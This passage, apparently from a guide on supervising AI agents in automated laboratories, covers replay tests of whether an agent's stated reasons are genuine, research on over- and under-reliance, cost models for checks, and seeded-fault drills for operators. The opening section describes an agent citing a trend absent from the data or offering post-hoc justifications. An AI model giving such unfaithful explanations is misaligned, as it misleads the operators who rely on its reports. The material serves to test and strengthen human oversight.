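The operator also needs a control, because the agent may have reacted to the data being edited, whatever the edit was. In a third set of runs, the operator could keep the trend and change, by a similar amount, some results that the agent never mentioned. If the agent also chose well 12 in only about 4 of 20 of these runs, the earlier drop would be weak evidence that the trend had influenced its choice.

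The explanations from the edited runs are also worth reading. If the agent still cites a rising trend when all three signals are 35, it is describing a trend that isn't in the data. If it picks well 12 just as often but gives a different reason each time, the reasons look like justifications for a choice that had another cause. The operator could then test other possible causes, such as the well's position in the list, by shuffling the order of the wells.

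The Toronto system would suit this kind of test because its agent starts every turn from saved records and a simulated instrument can return stored measurements. Liu and colleagues used replay to study how the agent chose wells under different budgets, but they didn't test its stated reasons. Their single replay with 28 injections suggested that a generous budget changed the order of the agent's search. If it did, an explanation that mentioned only the chemistry would have been incomplete.

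### The limits of replay

A result of 17 in 20 counts against the stated reason but doesn't disprove it. The agent might have had two good reasons for choosing well 12, such as the trend and a published paper that recommends a high dose of oxidant. If the operator removed only the trend, the agent would still choose well 12 because of the paper, even though the trend had played a part in the original choice. To check for this, the operator would have to remove each reason separately and then both together.

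Some of the reasons an agent gives are also hard to remove from the data. The operator can set three numbers to the same value, but if the agent cites "general chemical knowledge", the records contain nothing to edit. Other edits produce data that no real experiment would give, and the agent's response to such data may reveal little about its usual behaviour.

The replay has to use the same model, instructions, tools and settings as the original decision. If a laboratory rents its model, the supplier may have replaced it since the decision, and the replay would test the new model instead. The laboratory should therefore record the exact model version with every decision and run important tests soon afterwards.

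Replaying a whole campaign is harder than replaying one choice because, once the agent chooses differently, it may ask for a measurement that nobody took. The Toronto team avoided this because it had measured all 28 wells, but most laboratories have data only for the experiments that the agent chose. Whole campaigns can also be expensive. Liu and colleagues ran only one at each of two large budgets because of the number of model calls. A single decision is cheaper to repeat, but the example above still needs 60 runs with the control.

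It makes sense to save this test for explanations that people intend to rely on again, such as the one about the boiling point. The operator can change the solvent from ethanol to diethyl ether in a copy of the records and let the agent plan the reaction 20 times against a simulated instrument, so that no ether is heated. If the agent still sets 65 °C in most of those runs, the boiling point is not controlling the temperature.

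## Deciding how far to rely on the agent

A replay test like the one above takes 60 runs, so it is practical for only a few decisions. For the rest, the operator spends a minute or two on the agent's proposal before accepting or rejecting it. Almost all the controlled experiments on how well people judge an AI's proposals used tasks other than laboratory work. In most of those below, people worked through product reviews, logic questions or mazes with an AI's help. Chemists probably make similar mistakes, but the percentages may differ.

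### Trust, reliance and reliability

Reliability is how often the agent is right on a given task. Trust is what the operator expects of the agent, and reliance is what the operator does with its recommendations. Each needs its own measurement. Measuring reliability requires checking recommendations against independent results. A questionnaire can measure trust, and a log of accepted and rejected recommendations can measure reliance.

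Feeling sure of a decision is a poor substitute for checking it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were in decisions they had made with an AI's advice. The average was about 5.8 when the advice was right and 5.7 when it was wrong. The difference was statistically significant but far too small to help anyone spot a bad decision.

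Reliability also varies by task, so an agent's success at one task is not a reason to trust it with another. At QuEra, Claude tuned a laser well but could not diagnose hardware faults. Ai2, a research institute that develops AI models and scientific tools, saw a similar gap when researchers at the healthcare provider Providence used its AutoDiscovery agent. The agent could find hypotheses that looked statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense without an expert's context.

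Trust calibration means matching an operator's trust to the agent's reliability on the task at hand. The survey *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) treats it as a decision that a supervisor makes case by case, and describes two ways of getting it wrong. Automation bias is the habit of deferring to the machine. The survey's example is the Patriot missile system, whose operators trusted its targeting and shot down a Royal Air Force jet. Algorithm aversion is the opposite habit of immediately overriding the machine.

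These habits lead to two kinds of error, which a laboratory can count:

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong recommendations accepted}}{\text{all wrong recommendations}}$$

$$\text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{right recommendations rejected}}{\text{all right recommendations}}$$

Both require checking later whether the agent's recommendations were right, including the ones the operator rejected. Laboratories can rarely check the rejected ones, because they don't run those experiments.

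### What scientists say they need

In November 2026, Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* reported interviews with 17 scientists from the natural, applied and social sciences. The interviewers asked where the scientists would welcome an agent's help, what could go wrong, and which safeguards they would need. Ai2 sorted the answers into five dimensions of trust. The questions in the right-hand column apply them to a laboratory agent:

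| Dimension | What an operator might ask |
|---|---|
| Validation | Can I check this result against something independent? |
| Privacy | Which files and data can the agent open? |
| Objectivity | Did it look for evidence against its favoured hypothesis? |
| Accountability | Who answers for the result? |
| Transparency | Can I see how it got there? |

Several scientists said they check an AI's answers against the original publications. They worried about confident answers with subtle errors, and about tools that retrieve only the studies that support a favoured idea. Ai2 adds that a researcher who automates part of a laboratory protocol, for example, needs to be confident that the system stays within limits on temperature and toxicity.

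The scientists did not agree on which tasks to hand over. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) mentions a biologist who declined to use AI to generate research ideas and an anthropologist who saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods. According to the same report, Ai2 called the study exploratory and said it was neither a survey of scientific opinion nor a test of particular agents. Interviews with seventeen people from an existing research network can show which concerns exist, but not how common they are. They also rely on people's accounts of their own behavior, which can be wrong even when sincere. For example, a scientist who reports checking every citation may skip some when busy.

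In *From Overload to Insights* (2026), participants in a scientific setting similarly said they would rely on a data-analysis agent if it cited its sources, explained what it was doing and let them intervene. But relying on an agent is only useful when the agent is right. An explanation that made people more likely to accept both right and wrong recommendations would be received well in interviews, even though it would lead to mistakes in the laboratory.

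Research on trust in materials science has mostly examined the models rather than the people using them. Amirian, Dale and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI for Materials Discovery*, scored 63 papers on whether they addressed seven properties, such as robustness to noise and performance on unfamiliar data. The median paper addressed five. These scores are useful for choosing a model, but an operator could still accept wrong recommendations from a model with all seven properties.

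### Why explanations help in some experiments and mislead in others

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested whether explanations make people better at catching an AI's mistakes. The studies involved 1,626 people and three tasks: classifying beer reviews as positive or negative, classifying book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. If the AI were much more accurate, people could improve simply by copying it.

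Participants who saw the AI's answer and its confidence labelled 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% for people working alone and 84% for the AI alone. People working with the AI also did better than either alone on the other two tasks. When participants also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words behind the AI's answer, they labelled 88% of the beer reviews correctly. Explanations did not significantly improve results on any task.

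On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer increased over-reliance, an effect hidden in the averages. People became more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, possibly because most people could see the AI's mistakes for themselves.

The confidence scores probably helped because they indicated where the AI was more likely to be wrong. In both sets of reviews, seven of its eight mistakes were in the less confident half of the examples. Bansal and colleagues had to correct the scores first because the raw ones were badly calibrated. A laboratory agent that writes "90% sure" may be right 90% of the time or 60%, and the operator can't know which until somebody has compared such statements with results.

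Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, got the opposite result with mazes. Across five studies, 731 participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, the software also highlighted the path to that exit. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

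The highlighted path reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 grids, but made no clear difference on small and medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") worked no better than giving no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw that version. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid 50 cents instead of one cent.

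Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the difference by how much effort checking takes. Seeing whether a line crosses a wall is much easier than solving a large maze, so people check. Reading the highlighted words in a beer review saves little effort over reading the whole review, and the highlighted words may also persuade the reader. This account fits both sets of results fairly well, though nobody has tested it on laboratory plans.

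*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI partners, found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI's by 12%. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment with 301 participants in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

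For the ethanol reaction, a paragraph arguing that a 15-minute feed follows standard practice would be a long, persuasive explanation. A chart comparing the planned feed time with the shortest one anyone has tested would be closer to the path that turns blue in the mazes. The mazes were easier to check because a wrong suggestion always came with a visible mistake. An explanation based on a wrong record of a bottle can look flawless, so the operator has to check the bottle itself.

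### Track records and answering first

An operator could also go by the agent's record. But as Cancro and colleagues point out, a supervisor can't tell from a 99% record whether the present case is the one in a hundred that fails. The record may also come from conditions unlike the present ones, as when an agent has made 200 good recommendations for reactions in water but has no record yet for reactions in tetrahydrofuran. Cancro and colleagues suggest showing how far a new case lies from the data the agent learned from, and consider high confidence useless if the case is probably outside the range of that data.

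People who know how accurate an AI has been don't necessarily use that information. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. They gave their own answer, then saw the AI's prediction, and finally saw an explanation. Their accuracy was 49.8% after the prediction and 48.8% after the explanation, although the explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81. If the AI was as accurate on these questions as it had been in the past, participants would have been right much more often by copying its predictions.

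That looks like under-reliance, and answering first may have contributed. People's odds of switching to a conflicting recommendation were about 42% lower for each additional point of confidence in their own answer. The stages always came in the same order, so it is unclear whether answering first made people stubborn or whether they would have ignored the AI anyway. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* also cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject advice they should have taken. A senior chemist may therefore need to see the agent's record on a task as much as a novice does.

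There are still good reasons to make an operator think before seeing the agent's argument. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick acceptance, such as a delay before the explanation appears. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and required alternative diagnoses serve the same purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such steps significantly reduced over-reliance compared with only showing explanations. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others did.

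These steps also have drawbacks. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that in the same experiment, the steps made people reject more correct predictions, and that people performed best with the designs they trusted and liked least. A laboratory that chose its approval screen based on operators' preferences could easily choose the wrong one.

Before the first run with a new reagent, the approval screen could require the chemist to enter the highest temperature they expect, and only then show the agent's estimate. If the chemist enters 75 °C and the agent's estimate is 66 °C, the two can discuss the difference. This step annoys people, so it is easier to justify when it is rare. If it appeared before every injection, approval fatigue would probably make it ineffective.

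### Two operators

Even with a complete record of decisions, it is easy to reward the wrong operator. In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 100 recommendations, 90 of them right, and two operators each review all of them.

| | Operator 1 | Operator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 88 | 80 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 2 | 10 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 7 | 3 |
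| Wrong recommendations rejected | 3 | 7 |
| Correct decisions | **91** | 87 |
| Over-reliance | 70% | **30%** |
| Under-reliance | **2%** | 11% |

Operator 1 makes more correct decisions. But suppose that a wrong acceptance costs 50, because it ruins a vessel, and a wrong rejection costs 1, because it delays an experiment by an hour. The losses are then

$$7 \times 50 + 2 \times 1 = 352 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 3 \times 50 + 10 \times 1 = 160$$

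The operator with the higher accuracy score loses more than twice as much as the other. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, and because most of the recommendations are right, accepting them usually raises the score. An operator who accepted all 100 without reading them would score 90, higher than Operator 2, and lose 500.

Operator 1 accepts four more wrong recommendations and rejects eight fewer right ones, so Operator 1 is better only if accepting a wrong recommendation does less than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may well be true in some kinds of research. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) describes trusting an agent too little as arguably worse than trusting it too much. But the article is about code for numerical experiments, where an operator can rerun a faulty program, so it would be a poor guide for a heated reactor.

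In this example, rejecting all 100 recommendations would lose only 90, less than either operator loses. Perhaps a loss of 1 is too low for rejecting a good recommendation, since a laboratory that rejects everything learns nothing. If 1 is right, this agent should not make this type of recommendation until somebody finds a better way to check it.

A laboratory should also be slow to blame Operator 1, because the comparison of over-reliance depends on only ten wrong recommendations. If two equally careful operators each reviewed ten wrong recommendations and tended to accept half of them, the numbers they accepted would differ by four or more about one time in nine by chance. The more reliable the agent is, the longer it takes to collect enough of its mistakes to judge the people supervising it, which is one reason to use seeded faults.

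### When a check is worth its cost

For each type of recommendation, the operator can accept without checking, reject without checking, or check and then decide. Let $p$ be the probability that the recommendation is wrong, $L$ the loss from a wrong acceptance and $r$ the loss from a wrong rejection. Checking adds a loss of $c$, catches a fraction $d$ of the wrong recommendations and leads the operator to reject a fraction $f$ of the right ones. The best choice is the one with the lowest expected loss. The last column uses the same agent and losses as before, and invented values for the check of $c = 0.2$, $d = 0.95$ and $f = 0.05$.

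| Choice | Expected loss per recommendation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept without checking | $pL$ | 5 |
| Reject without checking | $(1-p)\,r$ | 0.9 |
| Check, then decide | $c + p(1-d)L + (1-p)fr$ | **0.5** |

The check is worth doing here only because it catches 95% of the wrong recommendations. If it caught 80%, the expected loss would rise to about 1.2, and rejecting every recommendation would give a lower expected loss.

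An operator can't decide whether to check the agent's work from its reliability alone, because the decision also depends on how much a mistake would cost. If the agent is wrong once in 1,000 times and a mistake costs 50, accepting its work without a check loses 0.05 on average, which is less than the 0.2 that a check costs. If a mistake costs 5,000, the average loss rises to 5, and the check is worthwhile.

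The rule applies only to choices within the safety limits, because it requires putting a number on the harm from each mistake, and nobody should do that with an injury in order to skip a check. The estimate of $p$ has to come from the same task, and the estimate of $d$ from tests of the check rather than the operator's opinion of it.

*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* observes that the time bottleneck is moving from writing code to verifying it. A laboratory with a fast agent may have the same problem, so it is worth finding ways to make checking easier, as the highlighted path did in the large mazes.

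The payment experiment with the mazes suggests that people already weigh effort against reward in roughly this way, but they consider the effort and reward to themselves. An operator at the end of a shift has to spend ten tedious minutes on the check, while the laboratory pays for the vessel. A manager who praises operators for the number of experiments they run per week gives them another reason to skip the check.

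### Widening and withdrawing autonomy

Giving an agent more autonomy means removing a check or an approval gate. No published study seems to have tested when a laboratory should do this, so what follows is an inference from the costs above.

An agent's improvement is not by itself a sufficient reason to check its work less. *Agentic AI in Research*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, advises that more capable and autonomous agents need more careful review, because fluent output invites too much trust. It recommends treating the results of fully autonomous research as leads to verify. A laboratory can follow this advice and still remove some checks because the mistakes they would catch are rare and do little harm, but not because the agent sounds competent.

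In the example, the check stops being worth its cost when the agent is wrong less than about 0.5% of the time. Showing an error rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 570 consecutive correct recommendations, all on the same kind of task and all independently verified. That is feasible for routine measurements. If a mistake would cost 5,000, the requirement rises to about 57,000 recommendations, five times the number of instrument operations in the AutoDNA demonstration.

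For expensive mistakes, reducing the damage is therefore usually quicker than proving the agent reliable. A smaller vessel or a tested interlock might reduce the worst outcome from 5,000 to 50, which would cut the required record from 57,000 to 570. Operators should also extend the agent's autonomy one task at a time. A good record of repeating injections is a reason to stop requiring approval for repeats, but not for new reagents.

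After removing a check, the laboratory should still verify a random sample. Suppose that it checks one recommendation in ten, and that the agent's error rate jumps from 0.5% to 10%. With a check that catches 95% of mistakes, about 105 recommendations would go by on average before the first detection, and about ten of them would be wrong. Random checks are thus too slow to be the only protection. Some events should narrow the agent's autonomy immediately:

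| Event | Why the old record no longer applies | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model | The record belongs to another model | Restore the earlier approval gates and repeat the tests |
| A new solvent, reagent or scale | The agent has no results there | Approve those experiments individually |
| A repair or drift in an instrument | The same command may have a different effect | Verify results against a reference sample |
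| A mistake that could have injured someone | One case is enough to show that the safeguards have a gap | Stop that type of action until somebody finds the cause |
| Nobody on shift can judge the work | The check no longer catches anything | Allow only tasks that need no check |

A cluster of small mistakes is also a reason to restore the check. If the true error rate were still 0.5%, fewer than 1 in 200 sets of 20 checks would contain two or more mistakes, so the operator should not wait for a third. As with safety limits, it makes sense to let any operator withdraw autonomy at once, but to require a named person's agreement to widen it.

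Operators can also restrict the agent too much. If the agent misreads one peak and the operator responds by approving every injection by hand, the laboratory can no longer run unattended overnight, and tired people review hundreds of harmless requests. The operator could instead restore the check on peak identification, leave the injections alone, and rerun the agent on the stored file that it misread. If the cause was a wrong setting in the analysis software, the operator can still rely on the agent's record on injections, but not if the cause was a new version of the model, because the record came from the old one.

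## Testing whether the supervision works

Whether a check is worth the effort depends on how many mistakes it catches, but a laboratory may never learn of the mistakes that the operator misses. Laboratories can address this with seeded faults, which are errors deliberately placed in a plan, reading or explanation, in a safe setting, to see whether anyone catches them. Engineers already test machines this way. In research for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), researchers injected faults into digital control systems of the kind used in nuclear plants, partly to estimate the "coverage factor", the share of faults that a system handles correctly.

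Published tests of laboratory agents mostly leave out the operator, so the procedure below is a proposal that draws on those tests and on the experiments with people described earlier.

### What to compare

A laboratory that tests only the operator and agent together can't tell which of them caught a fault. It needs four groups:

| Group | What happens | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | Software approves every request automatically, on a simulated instrument | What the agent and the automatic checks stop without a person |
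| Operator alone | The operator plans and runs the same experiments without the agent | The mistakes people make anyway |
| Both together | The operator supervises the agent as in normal work | The result the laboratory actually gets |
| Both, with one interface feature removed | The same, but without the list of assumptions on the approval screen, for example | What that feature contributes |

The automatic checks stay on in all four groups. An operator working alone has no agent plan to review, so in that group the laboratory can seed faults only in the equipment and the readings. It has to count the operator's own planning errors separately.

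Suppose each of the other three groups faces the same 24 seeded faults. In this invented example, the agent alone stops 15, the operator and agent together stop 20, and they stop 19 without the list of assumptions. The operator therefore catches 5 of the 9 faults that get past the agent. A laboratory that tested only the full team would report that its supervision catches 83% of faults, which includes the 15 that the agent would have stopped alone. The list of assumptions seems to have helped with one fault, but that could easily be chance.

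The chance that a fault leads to an unsafe action is

$$P = (1 - c_s)(1 - c_o)$$

where $c_s$ is the share of faults that the agent and the automatic checks stop, and $c_o$ is the share of the remaining faults that the operator catches. Here that is 9/24 × 4/9, or about 17%. If the laboratory had instead tested its operator on easy faults that the software blocks anyway, it might have measured a catch rate of 90% and predicted 9/24 × 0.1, or about 4%. The faults for testing an operator should therefore be ones that get past the software.

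Tests of supervision must include real people, because a simulated partner, like the one in the ShapleyBO study, doesn't get tired or distracted. Adding a person can make the result worse, as it did in AutoLabs when people without laboratory expertise answered the agent's questions.

### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Unsafe actions executed | Commands that broke a safety limit and reached the device or its simulation |
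| Seeded faults caught | Faults that somebody stopped for the right reason, divided by all seeded faults |
| False alarms | Sound plans or runs that the operator stopped, divided by all sound ones |
| Time to intervene | From the first visible sign of the fault until the equipment is in a safe state |
| Corrections retained | Corrections that still work in a later run, divided by all corrections tested |
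| Workload | Minutes of attention, number of requests, and the operator's own rating |

Where the agent makes a recommendation, a missed fault is a case of over-reliance and a false alarm is a case of under-reliance.

The catch rate means little without the false alarms, since an operator who rejects everything catches every fault. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, combines the two rates into one measure of how well someone tells faulty cases from sound ones:

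$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. An operator who catches 90% of faults but stops 30% of sound plans has a $d'$ of about 1.8. One who catches 80% of faults and stops only 5% of sound plans has a $d'$ of about 2.5, so the second operator is better at telling faults from sound plans, although the first catches more faults. The laboratory's choice between them still depends on how much harm a missed fault would do.

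Average response times can hide late responses. If five operators respond to an overheating alarm after 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9 minutes, the average is 3 minutes. In the ethanol example, the liquid can reach its limit in 3 minutes, so the average looks barely acceptable, but one operator in five was far too late. Operators who never respond have no response time, so the average leaves them out and looks better than it should. Reporting the share of faults that operators dealt with before the deadline avoids both problems.

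To test whether a correction lasts, the laboratory should start a new session in simulation and try the original request, along with the "must refuse" and "must allow" cases from the rule's record. A test that repeats only the original request can't show whether the lesson was too narrow or too broad.

Operators can rate their own workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire used in many fields, whose six scales include mental demand, time pressure and frustration. The ratings matter because operators who catch every fault in a one-hour trial may not keep working that way for months.

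### Where to run the test

The safest setting is usually also the cheapest, so it makes sense to move to a more realistic setting only for questions the simpler one can't answer.

| Setting | What it can test | What it can't test |
|---|---|---|
| Archived data | Choosing experiments, interpreting results, reviewing reports | Experiments that nobody ran |
| Simulated instruments | Dangerous commands, stop controls, long campaigns | Anything the simulation leaves out, such as bubbles |
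| Harmless substitutes, such as coloured water | Pipetting, misplaced plates, alarms, handovers | Heat, gas and other effects of the real chemistry |
| Live equipment with the real chemistry | Whether sensors and procedures work under real conditions | Any fault that could hurt someone if nobody caught it |

The Toronto replay combined archived data with a simulated instrument. Liu and colleagues ran 23 campaigns across nine injection budgets from 1 to 28. They planned three campaigns at each budget but ran only one each at 20 and 28. A campaign succeeded if the agent named the best of the 28 wells.

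| Injection budget | Campaigns that named the best well | Chance that a random selection contains it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 of 6 | 4% or 7% |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 of 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 3 of 3 | 43% |
| 16 to 28 | 8 of 8 | 57% to 100% |

With 12 or more injections, the agent also ranked all six oxidant systems correctly every time. This is good evidence that it can choose informative measurements on this plate, although random selection is easy to beat. Liu and colleagues note that a fixed schedule or Bayesian optimisation could also exploit the layout of the plate, but leave that comparison to future work.

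The replay can't show whether an operator was paying attention, because operators had nothing to do. Nobody had tampered with the files, and the score depended only on the agent's answer. The replay therefore belongs in the "agent alone" group.

Researchers could use the same archive to test how vigilant chemists are when they review the agent's reports. They could swap the files of two wells in a copy of the data, let the agent write its report, and ask chemists to review it. The archive also contains three real problems (two failed sample transfers and one poor injection), all of which the agent flagged. Researchers could remove those flags and see whether the chemists find the problems themselves.

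### The fault trial at Carnegie Mellon

The Carnegie Mellon trial of the Model Hardware Standard came closer to a seeded-fault drill because it used real equipment. According to noze, the team connected a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras across three computers. The plate reader had no programming interface, only buttons on a screen. Writing the drivers and coordination software took about eight hours, compared with several weeks for a typical vendor's installation. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* identifies the agent as Claude Opus 4.8. Mint's *Anthropic’s new AI system lets lab machines talk to each other* names two of the researchers testing the system, computational biologist Jose Lugo-Martinez and his doctoral student Sina Barazandeh.

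The system blocked all six faults described earlier. noze calls this the only published evidence on safe behaviour from the standard's pilot projects. Anthropic's summary of the Carnegie Mellon work mentions the faster experiments but not the faults. Neither noze nor Digital Trends gives the number of attempts per fault or the number of false alarms. The software didn't block everything, since the same equipment later completed the dye experiment.

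Two of the six faults involved a missing or rotated plate. This seems a sensible choice, because Automata (2026), a laboratory automation company, reports that roughly 80% of its robotic-arm errors come from badly placed labware. The company took that figure from its own data and published it in an article promoting its error-handling product, so other laboratories should check it against their own error logs.

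All six were faults in the state of the equipment, which software could detect, so the trial provides evidence about the software's share, $c_s$, for only that type of fault, and none about the operator's share. An operator matters more when every device still reports that it is ready despite a fault, such as an objective that leaves out purity.

### Safety exams and practical tests

Two widely cited benchmarks test language models on laboratory work without an operator. One, *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024), gave 19 models up to 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios. In the scenarios, the models had to list hazards or predict the consequences of a dangerous action.

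The models did well on multiple-choice questions, with GPT-4o getting about 87% of the text-only ones right. When models had to list the hazards themselves, none scored above 70%. They averaged 70% on naming common hazards but 53% on spotting ways of carrying out the procedure improperly. Operators most need a second opinion on improper operation, because the label on a bottle of ethanol lists its hazards, but the danger of adding a catalyst all at once isn't on the bottle.

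GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, scored highest at listing hazards, with about 68%, partly because it wrote longer lists, which were more likely to contain the expected answers. When Zhou and colleagues required every model to list exactly 3, 5 or 10 hazards, GPT-4o beat GPT-4o-mini. A score that counts the expected hazards a model lists but ignores false alarms favors long lists, and a chemist who has to read 30 hazards for every plan may stop before reaching the important one.

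AFMBench tests language models on a real atomic force microscope, which feels a surface with a very fine tip. Driving the tip into the sample can damage both. In *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) gave four models 100 tasks, 66 of which used the part of the system that controls the microscope. GPT-4o did best, with a reported success rate of 65% and error rate of 29%, though these don't add up to 100%. Its most common error was faulty code, followed by failing to follow instructions, which Mandal and colleagues consider a safety concern.

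Exam scores didn't predict practical performance in their tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had outperformed the other models at answering questions about materials, but did much worse than GPT-4o at operating the microscope. Small changes to the structure of a prompt also changed the results substantially. A laboratory should therefore test the agent on its own equipment, keep the prompts fixed during a trial, and record what the operator types. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026), a newer study with a different kind of microscope, includes its task prompts and operator instructions word for word, along with tests of its safety mechanisms.

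Both benchmarks tested models that are now several generations old, so their percentages are weak evidence of how often a current model would fail. The Toronto agent used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5, and never submitted an unapproved method, but it had a far narrower job than the agents in AFMBench.

Even a perfect score for a current model wouldn't measure how operators respond to its output. If a model lists nine of ten hazards, a chemist might notice that one is missing, or might stop looking because the list seems complete. Zhou and colleagues mention a survey in which more than 30% of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame reported moderate to high trust in a language model's suggestions about experiments. The survey doesn't show whether that trust leads them to miss hazards. To find out, somebody would have to give chemists the same scenarios with and without the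 model's list.

### How many drills are enough

Suppose an operator catches every seeded fault in 30 independent drills. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of such a perfect record is $(1-p)^{30}$. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one for which that chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^{30} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

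An operator who has never missed a fault in 30 drills may still miss almost one in ten. After $n$ drills without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is about $3/n$, provided $n$ is reasonably large. Lowering this limit to about 1% takes about 300 drills without a miss.

| Result | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 0 misses in 6 | 39% |
| 0 misses in 30 | 10% |
| 1 miss in 30 | 15% |
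| 0 misses in 100 | 3% |
| 0 misses in 300 | 1% |

The first row has the same numbers as the Carnegie Mellon trial. Even 39% would be too optimistic for that trial, because the calculation assumes that the six faults were a random sample of those the system will encounter, but the team chose them deliberately.

At one drill a week, 300 drills would take almost six years, by which time the operator may have left. Ten operators could do 30 each, but those drills are not fully independent, because someone who overlooks one missing stirring command will probably overlook the next. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

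$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of drills per operator and $\rho$ measures how similar one person's results are to each other. If $\rho$ is 0.1, a modest value made up for illustration, the 300 drills give as much information as about 77 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 4%.

Software is much easier to test in bulk than people are. A validator can receive 300 different unsafe commands in an afternoon, although sending the same command 300 times counts as roughly one test because a fixed program gives the same answer each time. For a serious hazard, demonstrating a low miss rate is therefore more realistic for the software and the interlocks than for a person. If the software misses 1% of unsafe commands and the operator misses 10%, the combined miss rate is 0.1% only if the two fail independently. They will probably fail together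 if both rely on the same wrong record of what is in a bottle.

### A trial for a small laboratory

The following trial would test whether operators are better at catching faults when the approval screen has a "Not checked" section listing hazards that no rule covers. It would take six operators a few hours each. The design is untested, and its numbers are suggestions.

Somebody who won't take part prepares 40 plans with the agent's explanations, and places one fault in each of ten plans:

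| Type of fault (two of each) | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong aim | The request mentions yield and purity, but the plan optimises only yield |
| Omission | A heated step has no stirring |
| Wrong amount | A volume is ten times what the request implies |
| Wrong record | A photograph of the bottle doesn't match its entry in the inventory |
| False explanation | The agent cites a rising trend that is not in the data |

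Two experienced colleagues then confirm that each fault leaves a clue a careful person could find, and that the other 30 plans are sound. The organiser also runs all 40 plans on a simulated instrument with automatic approval to get the results for the agent alone. Any faulty plan that the software already blocks is replaced. Each operator plans two or three similar experiments without the agent, for the "operator alone" group.

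Each operator reviews all 40 plans in four sessions of about 50 minutes. Half the plans appear with the "Not checked" section and half without it. The organiser varies the order and swaps the halves between operators, so that each plan appears three times in each version. This gives 30 reviews of faulty plans and 90 of sound plans for each version of the screen. The operators fill in the workload questionnaire after every session.

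A trial this small can detect only a large effect. If operators catch 27 of 30 faults with the section and 18 of 30 without it, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time. For 27 and 23, the figure is about 30%. Both figures are somewhat too optimistic because they treat the reviews as independent. The organiser should therefore write down before the first session which results would lead to a change, so that nobody treats a weak result such as 27 to 23 as convincing afterwards.

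Operators will probably catch a larger share of faults in this test than in everyday work. A quarter of the test plans contain a fault, far more than operators normally see, and people who expect faults look harder for them. Adding one seeded plan a month to the normal queue, on a simulated instrument, would take longer but give a more realistic estimate.

Two short follow-ups cover the remaining measures. In the last session, each operator corrects one of the agent's mistakes. Two weeks later, the organiser opens a new session and tries the original request, a variation of it, and a similar but harmless request. Each operator also supervises one run on a real pipetting robot with coloured water, after the organiser has rotated a plate or emptied a container. The operator has to notice the problem and press the actual stop control, so the run also tests whether the control works.

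The physical precautions are mostly about making sure that a missed fault can't hurt anyone:

- The live runs use only water, food dye and empty vessels, with the heaters unplugged.
- Every interlock stays on. Nobody disables a safeguard to see whether the operator notices.
- An observer with the list of faults stands beside the equipment and can stop it at any time.
- Everyone knows a phrase, such as "this is real", that ends the drill immediately, so that nobody mistakes a genuine emergency for part of the test.

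The operators also need protection. They should know that the trial includes planted faults, though not where or when, and they should be free to decline or withdraw. Ideally, someone other than their manager recruits them, since a junior researcher may find it hard to refuse a manager. The results should carry code numbers instead of names and stay out of appraisals, or people will start rejecting everything to be safe. A university will probably require approval from its ethics committee before anyone publishes the results. The organiser should never make an operator believe that a colleague is in danger, and should explain every fault at the end, including those nobody caught.

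The organiser then removes every planted fault and ticks it off the list. A false reading in the optimiser's data would distort later choices of experiment, and a lesson the agent saved during a drill could carry over into a real campaign. A wrong inventory entry for a bottle would be the most dangerous fault to leave behind. The trial should use a separate copy of all these records from the start, and two people should confirm that the copy has been deleted before the next real run.
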